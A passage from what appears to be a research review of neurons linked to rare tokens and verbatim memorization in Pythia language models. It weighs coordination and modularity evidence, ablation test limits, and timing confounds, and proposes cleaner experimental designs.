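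*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) repeated the analysis with a stricter definition of rare tokens and mostly larger models, including Pythia 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B. The plateau contained about 1 percent of the neurons and was absent for common tokens. The abstract mentions training dynamics, but the reported results are for finished models, so the evidence for gradual development comes from the first paper.

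#### Whether these neurons work together

Both papers conclude that the influential neurons act as a coordinated group, but they are only somewhat coordinated, much less than the first paper's cosine similarities suggest. The average cosine similarity between their activations is 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. Two neurons can have a high cosine similarity simply because both are usually active, even if their activations do not rise and fall together. Correlation subtracts each neuron's average first, and the correlations in the same paper's appendix are tiny. For Pythia-410M, they are 0.036 within the boosting group and 0.052 within the suppressing group, compared with 0.007 for random neurons.

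The second paper and *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) both conclude that the neurons do not form clusters. The measure is modularity, which is higher when a network divides into groups with strong internal connections. In Pythia-1B, it was 0.39 for the plateau neurons and 0.17 for random ones. Plateau neurons scored higher in all five models tested, but the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B. The nonsignificant results in the other four models are weak evidence that there are no clusters, especially since the plateau neurons scored about twice as high as random ones in all three Pythia models.

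The tests of influence measured average loss on C4 text, not memorization. They show which neurons matter when a model predicts a rare word in ordinary text, but a neuron could matter for that without helping the model recite a passage from the Pile. The tests also looked only at the last MLP block, which excludes neurons like the German one, whose effect on phrases passes through later layers. It also excludes the lower layers, which Eichin et al. found matter most for memorized text.

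### Neuron roles and memorization at the same steps

Several studies come close, but none reports how the role of a fixed set of neurons changes as the model memorizes a fixed set of sequences. Eichin and colleagues ranked weights by their influence at different points in Pythia's training, but then removed them from the finished model. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* includes experiments on causal dependence at five stages of training, from step 1,000 to the final checkpoint. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave the MLP blocks to future work and note that these may hold a separate memorization signal.

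Without such a study, similar timing doesn't show that one change caused another. Pythia-70M learned to detect German at about step 512, and in Pythia-1B the loss on memorized sequences separated from the loss on controls at about the same stage. But the models were learning almost everything else in the same period, so general learning, the warm-up or both could have produced all of these changes.

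Later trends are no better as evidence. Over much of training, the effect of ablating the German neuron grew, and so did the share of training sequences that the deduplicated 12B model had memorized. These increases would be strongly correlated, but so would any two quantities that rise steadily during training, and these two come from different models and mostly different text.

A better test would choose the neurons and sequences in advance, ablate the neurons at every checkpoint, and include unmemorized text of the same kind that is equally easy to predict. Suppose that removing the German neuron lowered token accuracy by 12 points on memorized German passages and by 10 points on comparable unmemorized German text. At most 2 points of the drop would then be specific to memorization, and the rest would come from losing the ability to predict German. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also say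 their own work lacks a comparison matched for predictability.

Even this would show only that the model depends on the neurons at a given checkpoint. To find out whether a change in a neuron's role helps the model memorize, researchers would have to prevent the change. They could train two copies of a checkpoint on the same data and hold the neuron's activation constant in one. If both copies memorized a passage equally well and at the same step, the change would have been unnecessary. If the altered copy memorized less, the researchers would still have to check whether it had also become worse at predicting other text.

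*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model other than Pythia on TinyStories, a set of simple short stories, and reserved some neurons for repeated sequences during training. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. When the researchers removed the reserved neurons from their model, its loss on those stories rose to about 66 percent of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. The reserved neurons therefore held most of the memorization, but the shared neurons still gave the model some advantage on the repeated stories.

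The loss without the reserved neurons also began to rise late in training. The researchers suggest that the shared neurons held some of the memorized text at first and lost it with further training. If so, memorized text can move from one group of neurons to another while the model still reproduces it. However, the training method was designed to push memorization into the reserved neurons, and nothing in Pythia's training does that.
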